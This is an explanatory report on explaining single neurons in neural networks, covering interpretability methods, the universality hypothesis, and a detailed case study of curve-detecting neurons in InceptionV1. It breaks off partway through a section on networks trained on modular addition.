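# Explaining single neurons in neural networks: which explanations can be reused, and what they leave out

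## What it means to explain a neuron and to reuse the explanation

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of small arithmetic units called neurons. Programmers decide how many neurons there are and how they connect. Training then sets the weights, the numbers that determine what each neuron does. Because people don't choose the weights by hand, they don't know in advance what a given neuron is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining the inside of trained networks. Explaining neurons one at a time is one of the field's older approaches.

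Explaining a neuron is slow work, and a large network has millions of neurons, so it matters a lot whether an explanation also holds for other inputs, neurons or networks.

### A neuron with two inputs

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a nonlinear function:

$$a = \sigma(w_{in} \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, $w_{in}$ the list of input weights, $b$ the bias and $a$ the activation, the single number that comes out. The simplest common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then multiplies $a$ by a second list of weights, the output weights $w_{out}$, and adds the result, $a \cdot w_{out}$, to the numbers that later layers receive.

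Suppose a neuron has two inputs, the brightness of a left patch and the brightness of a right patch of an image. Its input weights are $(1, -1)$, its bias is $-0.2$ and its output weights are $(2, -3)$.

| Left | Right | Sum with bias | Activation | Added downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | (0.8, −1.2) |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0 | (0, 0) |

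This neuron activates when the left patch is brighter than the right one by more than 0.2. Its weights produce that response by subtracting the right patch's brightness from the left's and then subtracting 0.2. Working out how the weights produce a response is much harder in a deep network, because the inputs are themselves the activations of earlier neurons, and we have to follow the weights back through them. Downstream, the neuron raises one number and lowers another, which may matter a lot or not at all, depending on what later layers do with them.

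Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that a description can cover the causes of a component's activation or its consequences, and should preferably cover both. Most descriptions do not cover both. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, sort research on language-model neurons by perspective and find that studies of what activates a neuron are probably the most common, while studies that relate a neuron's input to its output are rare.

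A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same weights at each position in an image, producing a map with one activation per position. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, note that most researchers call the unit that produces the whole map one neuron, though some use the word for a single position in the map.

### Where a neuron sits in a language model

Current language models are transformers. They cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds the result of its computation back in, so the stream at any depth equals the starting values plus everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no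 processing of its own. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. The neurons are in the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which alternate with the attention layers and work on each position separately.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. These depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

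Layer normalisation complicates the analysis. Before a layer takes its input, the model recentres the residual stream and divides it by a measure of its spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues fold most of this into the neighbouring weights, which leaves one scaling factor that varies with the input. For many purposes that factor is harmless. But a neuron that adds a large vector to the stream changes the factor, which rescales every other component's contribution. An analysis that holds the factor fixed will miss this effect.

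### Three families of method

Weight analysis explains a neuron from its learned weights, without relying on a sample of inputs. The weights fully explain the two-patch neuron, because anyone who knows $(1, -1)$ and $-0.2$ can compute its activation for every possible image. In a hidden layer, weights mean little until the researcher knows what the inputs represent. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which has to start with naming the variables. They "name" each earlier neuron with a picture optimised to activate it, then look at the largest weights.

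When neurons are several layers apart, Voss and colleagues multiply the weight matrices in between, leaving out the nonlinear functions, and call the product "expanded weights". This often reveals a simple structure, but it can also be badly wrong. If one neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$, another computes $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, and a third adds the two, the third outputs the absolute value of $x$, which depends entirely on $x$. Without the ReLUs, the sum becomes $x - x = 0$, which shows no connection at all. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in real neurons that detect boundaries between finely and coarsely patterned regions, whichever side the fine pattern is on. There are also many small weights that nobody has time to inspect, and they say they don't know how much these weights matter.

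Logit attribution applies weight analysis to the model's output. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by a neuron's output weights, $W_U w_{out}$, gives one number per token. That number times the neuron's activation estimates how much the neuron adds to the token's logit. For example, suppose the toy neuron is in a language model with a two-number residual stream and three tokens, whose rows in $W_U$ are $(1, 0)$ for "cat", $(0, 1)$ for "dog" and $(1, 1)$ for "fish". The products are 2, −3 and −1. At an activation of 0.4, the neuron adds 0.8 to the logit for "cat" and subtracts 1.2 from "dog" and 0.4 from "fish".

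Logit attribution captures only what Sharkey and colleagues call the direct effect. It leaves out the indirect effect, which the neuron has through later layers that take its output as input. This indirect effect is small for a neuron in the last layer but may be most of the neuron's total effect for one in the second. In early layers, the residual stream also may not yet be in the format that the unembedding matrix requires. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raises this limitation for the logit lens, a related method that applies the unembedding matrix directly to the residual stream at intermediate layers.

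To build an activation dataset, researchers run the model on a large collection of inputs and record the activations that each input causes. Gerstner and Schütze, for instance, ran a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20 million tokens of text. For each neuron, they kept average activations and lists of the 16 texts with the most extreme activations. A person, or now often another language model, then studies the top examples and proposes what they have in common.

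The proposal can fit every recorded input and still be wrong. Suppose the right patch is dark in all the collected images, with brightness 0.1. The toy neuron then activates whenever the left patch exceeds 0.3, and the natural label is "bright left patch". That label is wrong for images that are bright all over, because the neuron doesn't activate on them. This also happens with real models. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same directions in its activations very different meanings depending on which texts they saw. Studying the weights avoids this dependence on the collected inputs, but the weights don't show which of the possible inputs ever occur.

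Spectral analysis, the last family, breaks a response or a weight matrix into simple parts and asks whether a few of them do nearly all the work. The parts may be waves. Any list of $N$ numbers is a sum of terms of the form

$$A_k \cos(2\pi k n / N + \varphi_k)$$

where $n$ is the position in the list. Each term is a Fourier component, with a frequency $k$, an amplitude $A_k$ and a phase $\varphi_k$. If a neuron's activations on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 4, 2, 0 and 2, then the whole response is a constant 2 plus one wave of amplitude 2 that completes a single cycle over the four inputs. Every list has such a decomposition, so finding one explains nothing by itself. It becomes informative when two or three components reproduce a list of a hundred numbers.

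For a matrix $M$, the parts are directions. The singular value decomposition finds perpendicular input directions $v_i$ of length one that $M$ turns into perpendicular output directions $u_i$, each stretched by a factor $\sigma_i$:

$$M v_i = \sigma_i u_i$$

The $v_i$ and $u_i$ are the singular vectors, and the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. A matrix with singular values 3 and 0.01 shrinks inputs along one of its two input directions almost to zero. A related idea is the eigenvector, a direction $v$ that the matrix only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue.

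Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to test whether attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, copy tokens. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that a group of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model did significant copying, which agreed with their direct inspection of the weights. They warned that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logit of some token it supposedly copies, so the eigenvalues can hide exceptions.

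### Tests of cause

What these methods produce are hypotheses. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has commonly treated them as conclusions. A test of cause changes the neuron's activation by force and measures what happens to the output. If $M$ is now a score for the model's behaviour, such as the probability of the right answer, the effect on an input $x$ is

$$M(\text{normal run on } x) - M(\text{run on } x \text{ with } a \text{ replaced})$$

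Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with either zero or its average value, and the choice can matter. If a neuron's activation stays near 5 on every input, later layers may depend on that constant, and setting it to zero does damage unrelated to the information the neuron carries.

Feucht and Bau describe a scene-classification network in which ablating a unit that responds to snow (setting it to zero) cut accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%. That is strong evidence that the unit has a downstream role. Finding no effect after an ablation is weaker evidence that a unit has no role, because other parts of the network may compensate for its loss. Forcing a unit to a chosen value can also put the network into a state that never arose in training, where its behaviour is poor evidence of how it normally works.

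Activation patching takes the replacement value from a run on a different input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If a researcher copies a component's activation from the Italian run into the French one and the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information that distinguishes the two countries. The test can't detect information that the prompts share, so a neuron that helps determine that the answer should be a city would show no effect, however important it is.

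Causal effects also depend on context. In an image-generating network that Feucht and Bau discuss, switching on the "door" units made the network draw an extra door in sensible places, but switching them on in the sky produced nothing. The explanation "these units draw doors" is therefore true but incomplete, because it omits where the units have this effect.

### Reusing an explanation, reusing a method

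Suppose another neuron in the toy network has input weights $(-1, 1)$ and bias $-0.2$. The old explanation still works if we swap left and right. We reuse an explanation when the same account, with at most a changed parameter, correctly describes another neuron. A neuron with weights $(1, 1)$ and bias $-1.5$, however, activates only when both patches are bright. Reading the weights works here too, but it produces a new explanation, so we have reused only the method. Papers often report that a technique "generalises" without separating these two kinds of reuse, though they save quite different amounts of labour, because a reusable method still leaves one explanation to write per neuron.

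There are four places to which an explanation might carry over:

1. New inputs to the same neuron. An account built from encyclopedia articles may or may not survive contact with computer code.
2. Other neurons in the same model, such as a family of neurons that detect the same shape at different angles.
3. The same architecture trained from another random seed. Training starts from random weights, and the seed is the number that determines them. Neuron 1,200 in one model has no reason to resemble neuron 1,200 in the next, so somebody first has to find the counterpart, if there is one.
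4. Other architectures, where the number of layers, the nonlinear function and even the formula for a neuron may differ.

For the last two, "the same neuron" needs a definition. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five respects in which components of two models can correspond: what they do, where they sit, when in training they appear, how they connect to other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. Components can correspond in some of these respects but not others. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine seeds of each of four sizes of the Pythia language models. These heads appeared at about the same time in all the models, around training step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, but their position varied considerably more. Trott measured only where the heads attend,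 which doesn't establish how the rest of the model uses them, and a head is not a neuron. Still, the result suggests that position may be a poor guide to finding a neuron's counterpart in another model. At a minimum, the counterpart should do the same thing.

Even a correct explanation leaves something unexplained, which this report calls its residue. The explanation may not account for all of the neuron's activations, as when a neuron labelled "snow" also activates on some images without snow. It may predict the activations well without explaining what causes them, because nobody has traced the earlier weights. It may describe when the neuron activates but not what effect that has. Or it may be broadly right but numerically inaccurate, which leaves an approximation error.

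This last kind is the easiest to measure. Barez and colleagues divide the squared error of a reconstruction by the variance of the true activations. For a single neuron with activation $a$, predicted activation $\hat a$ and average activation $\bar a$, the unexplained share is

$$\frac{\text{average of } (a - \hat a)^2}{\text{average of } (a - \bar a)^2}$$

Suppose the toy neuron's activations on four images are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.8, and a rough explanation ("0.5 if the left patch is clearly brighter, otherwise 0") predicts 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. The squared errors add up to 0.10 and the squared deviations from the average to 0.44, so the explanation leaves about 23% of the variance unexplained. For comparison, Barez and colleagues say that a typical circuit (a set of connected components that produces some behaviour) explains 60 to 80% of the behaviour.

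A low average is somewhat reassuring, but it would barely change if the neuron responded to something quite different on one input in 100,000.

### Do the same neurons turn up in other models?

The best-known answer comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which makes three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. One of them, the universality hypothesis, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A feature here is a property of the input that a neuron or combination of neurons responds to.

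They acknowledged that their evidence was anecdotal. They had seen neurons that detect curves, and neurons that detect a change from coarse to fine pattern, in several image classifiers with different architectures, and also in models trained on pictures of places instead of objects. They also noted that correlated features could be mistaken for the same feature. For example, a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would activate on many of the same pictures. Properly demonstrating that models share a feature would require characterising it closely, finding that feature rather than a correlated one in many models, and then showing that the weights connecting it to other features have the same structure in each.

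If the hypothesis is true, researchers could build the "periodic table of visual features" that Olah and colleagues imagined, a catalogue filled in once and then consulted for every new model. That would justify spending thousands of hours on one network. If the hypothesis is mostly false, each explanation applies only to the model it came from. Researchers would have to pick a few models of special importance to society and hope that these stop changing every year, which hasn't happened so far. Olah and colleagues didn't think a negative answer would be fatal to the study of circuits. It would change which studies are worth the effort, though, and a month spent on a single neuron would be the hardest to justify.

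In later work, Barez and colleagues split the hypothesis into weak universality, where models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, and strong universality, where their internal representations converge too. They find that recurring patterns across models support the weak form, but that the strong form has less support and the results for it have proved fragile. An explanation that describes an algorithm is therefore more likely to apply to other models than one that lists weights.

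There is a simple mathematical reason for part of this. As Elhage and colleagues observe, one can rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Rotate a neuron's input and its input weights by the same rotation $R$, and

$$(R w_{in}) \cdot (R x) = w_{in} \cdot x$$

The rotation leaves the neuron's activation the same on every input but can change all of the individual weights. Two models could therefore contain the same neuron even if their raw weights look nothing alike. Products such as $W_U w_{out}$ stay the same, because the unembedding matrix rotates along with the other weights. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues, from experiments on a toy transformer and the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, that separately trained networks learn the same features up to a rotation of this kind. It predicts that, after correcting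 for the rotation, tools based on activations will transfer between models better than tools based on weights.

Neurons don't have this freedom, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so mixing two neurons changes what the layer computes. We can therefore ask whether a particular neuron has a counterpart in another model, and so far few do. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) found that 1 to 5% of neurons consistently activate on the same inputs across five seeds. By that measure, explanations of what activates the other neurons don't carry over to any single neuron in another model.

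## Curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. It has around 10,000 neurons and sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. From 2018, a team at OpenAI that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata tried to understand the network neuron by neuron. They focused most on ten neurons in the fifth layer, which is called 3b. These neurons respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds to a different orientation. The team expected to study these ten neurons for a week but ended up spending months on them.

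Curves made a useful test case because, according to Olah and colleagues, they lie between features that most researchers agree neurons detect, such as straight edges, and features that many doubt they detect, such as ears or faces. Curves are also easy to draw, and layer 3b is close enough to the input that a researcher can follow the weights back to the pixels. InceptionV1 learned to find curves while learning to name objects, although nobody trained it to find them.

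The team made four claims about the ten neurons:

- Causality: the neurons respond to curves themselves, and not to something that usually accompanies curves.
- Generality: they respond to many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii and whatever the colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: they have no meaningful second function.
- Family: together they cover every orientation.

"Causality" here is only about what activates the neurons, not about their effect on the network's final answer.

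### What activates neuron 3b:379

Most of the detailed evidence comes from one neuron in the family, 3b:379 (neuron 379 of layer 3b). The team began with feature visualisation, which creates a picture by adjusting its pixels step by step to raise a neuron's activation. Everything in the finished picture is there because it made the neuron more active, so the method tests for causation and not just correlation. The pictures for 3b:379 showed curves, even when the team added a term that rewarded pictures for differing from one another. If the neuron had responded equally to curves and, say, fur, some of those pictures should have shown fur.

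Feature visualisation only shows what activates a neuron most, so the team recorded neuron 3b:379's activations across ImageNet to see its ordinary behaviour. Before the ReLU, its average value was about −200, and it activated in 11% of cases. Among these activations, strong ones were exponentially rarer than weak ones. The strongest came from curves much like the visualised one, and weak ones came from curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines and images without curves, and the most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation.

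Many of the pictures that activated 3b:379 most were of clocks, so it might be a clock detector. The team checked this with attribution, which multiplies each earlier neuron's activation by its weight to 3b:379 to get that neuron's contribution to the total before the ReLU. They then used feature visualisation to draw what the contributing neurons respond to. The drawings showed that the curves in the pictures had activated 3b:379.

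Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, with equal numbers from each band of activation, without seeing the activations. The labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve" (more than 45 degrees off). They matched the activations well, but a fair number of images that activated the neuron were labeled "unrelated". Attribution drawings revealed faint curves in many of these, and the team suggested that the neuron was better than a person at spotting them. That may be true, though the drawings aren't a fully independent check. The neuron's largest weights come from earlier curve and line detectors, so a drawing of what activated it will tend to contain curves.

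Strong activations are so rare that they barely show up on a plot of how often each activation level occurs. Most of the images labelled as curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors, because even a small error rate among the huge number of weak cases produces more mislabelled images than there are strong cases. For the same reason, they did not report what share of all curves the neuron detects.

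Weighting each activation by its size shows how much different kinds of images contribute to a neuron's total output. Suppose that out of 100 image patches, 89 give an activation of 0, ten give 5 and one gives 50. The strongest patch is 1% of the patches but supplies half of the total activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the expected activation of neuron 3b:379.

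The other 45% came from images that Cammarata had labelled as something else. The team attributed this to a mixture of labelling errors and noisy images that wrongly activated the neuron. This makes purity the least secure of the four claims. Olah and colleagues conclude only that any other stimulus that activates the neurons must be rare or have a weaker effect.

### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

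Photographs aren't labelled with the radius and orientation of each curve in them, so the team drew curves with different combinations of the two and recorded the neuron's activation for each. The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on ImageNet, even though they were simple shapes. Changing the colours or filling in the shapes made little difference, which supports the generality claim.

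Tighter curves activate the neuron over a wider range of orientations, so its activations form a rough triangle on a chart of orientation against curvature. This happens because a tighter arc is more likely to include a stretch at an orientation the neuron detects. In the extreme cases, a circle contains a curve of every orientation and a straight line contains none.

Because the neuron tolerates such a wide range of radii, it could conceivably detect anything in the right orientation. The team tested this with drawings of corners. A corner activated 3b:379 partially when one of its sides lay along the tangent of the preferred curve, and most strongly when the corner as a whole came closest to that curve. When the team rounded the corner off in stages, the strongest activation rose at each stage, which is good evidence that curvature itself matters.

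To test whether the ten neurons form a family, the team took photographs that activated one of them, rotated the photographs and recorded all ten neurons. The resulting plot is a joint tuning curve, which shows how each neuron's activation changes as one property of the input, here its angle, changes. Each neuron's activation rose and fell in a bell shape around its own preferred angle, and as one neuron became inactive, the neuron with the next preferred angle became active. The ten therefore detect rotated versions of the same feature.

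### How the weights build a curve detector

The network builds its curve detectors in stages. Neurons in the first layer respond to short edges at particular angles. The next layer combines them into edge detectors that respond regardless of which side is darker, and the third layer contains line detectors and very small curves. Layer 3a has early curve detectors, and layer 3b combines those with lines to form full curve detectors.

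For the last step, the researcher needs the weights from layer 3a to one neuron in 3b. Each earlier neuron has a grid of 5 by 5 weights, one for each position in the window, and the value before the ReLU at image position $p$ is

$$z(p) = b + \sum_c \sum_{\delta} W_c(\delta)\, a_c(p+\delta)$$

where $c$ runs over the earlier neurons and $\delta$ over the 25 positions, with $a$ and $b$ as before. The grids that Olah and colleagues show are expanded weights, which skip a small intermediate layer and its ReLU, so they are a slight simplification.

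When the early detector and the full one had similar orientations, the large positive weights between them lay along a curve, surrounded by small or negative weights. The full detector in effect adds up evidence for a small piece of the curve at each point along the arc. Early detectors with the opposite orientation had negative weights along the same arc.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arc passes through five positions. At each position, the weight is +1 from the matching early detector and −1 from the opposing one, and the neuron's bias is −5. A well-placed curve that gives the matching detector an activation of 2 at all five positions produces 10 − 5 = 5. A nearly straight line that gives it the same activation at only two positions produces 4 − 5 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. An upside-down curve activates the opposing detector instead and produces −10 − 5 = −15, which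 also becomes 0. The photographs produced the same pattern, including the strongly negative values for opposing curves.

The other nine neurons need no new explanation. Write $W_{\theta,\alpha}(\delta)$ for the weight from an early detector with orientation $\alpha$ to a full detector with orientation $\theta$. If $R_\varphi$ is a rotation by the angle $\varphi$, then

$$W_{\theta+\varphi,\,\alpha+\varphi}(R_\varphi\,\delta) \approx W_{\theta,\alpha}(\delta)$$

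If we turn both detectors by the same angle, the pattern of weights between them turns too. The match can only be approximate, because a 5 by 5 grid can't represent most rotations exactly. Mathematicians call this property equivariance, and *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), from the same team, documents it in other families of neurons. Here it reduces how much we have to understand by a factor of roughly 50, since the neurons that feed the curve detectors also come in rotated sets. We can reuse the explanation in the strict sense, changing only the orientation.

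### A version written by hand

If the explanation is right, someone should be able to use it to build a curve detector without training. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report setting a network's weights by hand, following their account of how edges become lines and lines become curves. When they showed the same drawn curves to this network and the trained one, the hand-made neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

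The reimplementation has about 50,000 parameters. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a talk, Olah describes it as covering hundreds of neurons over five layers, with a small Python program filling in the weights. The program can be short because the neurons include rotated copies of the same patterns, so a programmer can specify a pattern once and have the computer rotate it.

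Building a working detector from the written account is stronger evidence than reading weights alone, because a vague or mistaken account would probably have failed to produce one. But the hand-made network did not handle varied colours and textures as well as InceptionV1 does, and the comparison used simple drawings, where that weakness hardly matters. So the account covers the geometry of curve detection but omits at least some of what makes the natural neurons work on photographs, and working on photographs is a large part of the generality claim. Some of what is missing may lie in the many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues said they didn't understand.

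The weights also show where the curve detectors' output goes next. Later neurons combine it to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and Olah and colleagues found that they use it in the expected way. This explains the immediate effects of the ten neurons, but not how much the network's ability to name objects depends on them.

### Curve neurons in other layers

InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four consecutive layers, and the explanation of the 3b neurons fits those in the other layers less well. In the third layer, some neurons respond to several nested curves at once, and others to a line with smaller lines sticking out of it. These neurons also activate weakly for curves facing the opposite way, which the team called echoes. The early curve detectors in 3a still have echoes, but they are gone by 3b.

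The description "curve detector" starts to mislead in 4a, the layer after 3b. Neuron 4a:406 looks like a detector of upward-facing curves that also responds at two other angles. The photographs that activate it suggest a simpler reading, that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. A tilted circle has curves at more than one orientation, so we should expect the extra responses. The team acknowledged that choosing between "curve" and "cup" was partly a matter of judgement in this layer. A researcher who reused the label from 3b because 4a:406 responded to a few drawn curves would have misdescribed the neuron.

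### Curve neurons in other networks

The team also claimed that every vision model they had explored in detail contains curve-detecting neurons. The evidence is very uneven:

| Network | How the team checked |
|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | All the tests described above |
| AlexNet, VGG19, ResNetV2-50 | They displayed example neurons side by side |
| InceptionV3, networks trained on photographs of places, plain convolutional networks trained on ImageNet | They reported having seen such neurons |

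These networks differ considerably in design, so it is significant that curve detectors keep appearing in them. But Olah and colleagues gave no tuning curves, hand-labelled images or comparisons of weights for the networks other than InceptionV1, so their evidence for those networks falls short of the standard of proof they had set themselves.

The team planned three articles on the curve family, covering behaviour, circuits and a comparison of models. The first two appeared in the Circuits thread, but none of the thread's nine articles is the comparison. This leaves us with good reason to believe that neurons responding to curves are common in convolutional networks, but much less reason to believe that the full explanation of 3b:379 is true of any neuron outside InceptionV1.

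*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022), a later paper, examines conv4:53, a neuron in a different convolutional network. Unlike 3b:379, this neuron responds to arcs at more than one orientation. The researchers removed the weights that had little to do with a chosen set of pictures and found separate sets of weights for arcs at different rotations, but a shared set for arcs of different sizes at the same rotation. They also suggest that corners partially activate arc detectors because a corner is tangent to the arc at its ends. The OpenAI team had found much the same with 3b:379, so this explanation seems to carry over to conv4:53.

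*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) repeats the tuning-curve test on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The model's second layer contains curve detectors that each activate at a specific angle and together span all angles. The paper also traces how one detector of upper-half curves, in a slightly later layer, gets its input. Colour contrasts combine into lines, lines combine into a simpler curve detector, and that detector combines with further lines to form the final one. This sequence is close to the one in InceptionV1, even though the two architectures have little in common.

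These detectors, however, are directions in a layer's activations rather than single neurons. The researchers found them with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. When the researchers and 16 non-experts rated neurons and directions without knowing which were which, both groups found the neurons much harder to interpret in every layer. The circuit the researchers traced also bypasses the attention layers and averages over the image patches, so it shows which features lead to which but not how the transformer combines them. Only the outline of an algorithm carries over to the vision transformer, where no neuron has been matched to 3b:379.

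### The missing curve detectors

The family claim is flawed because the ten neurons do not cover every orientation well. The OpenAI team plotted their tuning curves around a circle, with distance from the centre showing how strongly each neuron responded at that angle. The plots had two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, where no neuron in the family responded much. The team's partial explanation was that layer 3b also has "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves at two very different orientations and help to fill the gaps.

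A double curve detector looks like a polysemantic neuron, so the layer might represent the missing orientations without separate neurons for them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for them using sparse autoencoders trained on 5 billion activations from ImageNet pictures. Gorton then tested the resulting directions with drawn curves, using the same test as the OpenAI team. Some directions closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at several of the missing orientations.

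Gorton also decomposed one of the double curve detectors, 3b:359, mainly into three directions, one for each of the two curves and a third that responded to both. The third might have been a failure of the method, so Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many directions at once. As the penalty increased, the double-curve direction weakened and the two single-curve directions strengthened. This fits the idea that 3b:359 carries two separate curve signals, though a strong enough penalty could perhaps also split a single signal.

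Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents its results as examples, without a systematic defence. The autoencoder for 3b covered only one of the layer's parallel branches, the one with the 5 by 5 weights, because Gorton assumed that each feature would stay within a branch. Gorton's later experiments showed that many features spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in that branch. This doesn't undermine the curve detectors Gorton found, but the method may have missed others. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also gives examples of features that spread across layers, and concludes that much work remains before anyone understands the whole network.

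The new detectors respond to curves in the same way as the ten neurons, but at different orientations, so the description of the neurons' behaviour also applies to them. Gorton tested only responses to curves, so it is not yet known whether the weights build the new detectors in the same way. The new detectors also show the limits of studying neurons one at a time, because even a perfect description of all ten would not explain how the layer represents a curve whose orientation falls in a gap between theirs.

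Gorton's second paper, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), automated the search for rotated copies. Gorton trained a variant of the autoencoder on layer 3b to predict, from the activations for an ordinary image, the activations for that image in 16 rotations and for the mirror image of each. The directions it learned fell into clusters that largely matched the families the OpenAI team had identified by hand. It also distinguished curves from lines without being trained on that distinction, because a line looks the same after half a turn and a curve only after a full one. The method can be reused to find where one explanation covers many features.

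Gorton also mentions evidence that the curve features form a manifold, which here means they vary continuously instead of coming in a fixed number of separate types. If so, the ten neurons are better seen as ten points on a continuous range of orientations than as a complete set of parts.

### Fine lines and fragile responses

The curve detectors also respond to something that has no obvious place in the account. Small lines at right angles to a curve, on either side of it, make them more active. The team called this combing, since the lines in the visualised pictures look like the teeth of a comb. They considered several explanations and favoured none of them:

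- Many curved things in the modern world have such lines, such as wheels with spokes and clocks with marks around the rim.
- Combing might let curve detectors help to detect fur.
- Perpendicular lines might make a curve stand out more from its surroundings than a plain background would.
- It might be a side effect of a shortcut in how the network builds curve detectors, with no use of its own.

Combing occurs in curve detectors from many models, including some trained on photographs of places. The team also noted a hint of it in a macaque monkey. Another group had searched for the image that most excited a cell in the animal's visual cortex, and one of the most effective was a circle with lines sticking out. The recurrence of this odd detail across models is some evidence that their curve detectors are built in a similar way. The evidence isn't strong, because the team also saw combing in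 line detectors and in detectors for nearly every other shape derived from lines.

The triangle of activations on the chart for the drawn curves was full of thin wisps, so changes in angle or radius too small for a person to notice could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The team found the same fragility in other families, as early as the second layer. They had varied only two properties of a drawing, and suspected that a search over all the pixels would find worse cases. The explanation "3b:379 detects curves at this orientation" therefore describes the neuron's typical response well, but predicts its exact activation for a particular curve poorly.

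## Neurons in networks trained on modular addition

Curve detectors form a family because their task has a symmetry. Rotating the picture makes a different neuron in the family respond to the same curve. Modular addition has an exact symmetry, which researchers know about before they look inside a network. To add two numbers modulo $p$, we add them and keep the remainder after dividing by $p$. For example, 8 + 6 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. A network trained on this task receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and has to output $c = (a+b) \bmod p$. It receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, so it has to learn from examples that 8 comes after 7.

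With $p = 113$ there are only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can record a neuron's activation on every one. If an explanation matches all of these activations, it can't later fail on an untested input.

### Why waves suit the task

In effect, each neuron has one list of $p$ weights for the first number, $a$, with one weight for each value of $a$, and a similar list for the second number, $b$. A Fourier transform breaks each list into waves of the form $\cos(wa + \varphi)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. The frequency $k$ is a whole number, so the wave repeats every $p$ steps, just as the numbers return to 0 after $p-1$. For $p = 113$ there are 56 different frequencies.

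Waves are a natural choice because adding $b$ to $a$ is a shift, and a shifted wave is easy to write down:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Every shift gives a mixture of the same two lists, $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and $b$ only sets the proportions. With lists that have a bump at a single number, we would need a separate list for each of the 113 shifts.

### How a neuron can carry information about a + b

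The formula above requires multiplication, but a neuron only adds up its weighted inputs before it applies its nonlinear function. Suppose its weights are waves of one frequency, so the total is $\cos(wa) + \cos(wb)$. This contains no wave in $a+b$. Now suppose, to keep things simple, that the nonlinear function squares the total. The product-to-sum identity $2\cos x \cos y = \cos(x+y) + \cos(x-y)$ then gives

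$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)^2 = 1 + \tfrac12\cos 2wa + \tfrac12\cos 2wb + \cos w(a+b) + \cos w(a-b)$$

The fourth term is the one the network needs, and the rest get in the way. A second neuron can remove most of them. Give it the same frequency but different phases, +90 degrees for $a$ and −90 degrees for $b$, so that its total before squaring is $-\sin(wa) + \sin(wb)$. On a clock face ($p = 12$, $k = 1$), the two neurons respond like this:

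| $a$, $b$ | Sum | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 5 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.268 |
| 2, 3 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.018 | 0.268 |
| 5, 0 | 5 | 0.018 | 0.250 | 0.268 |
| 2, 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

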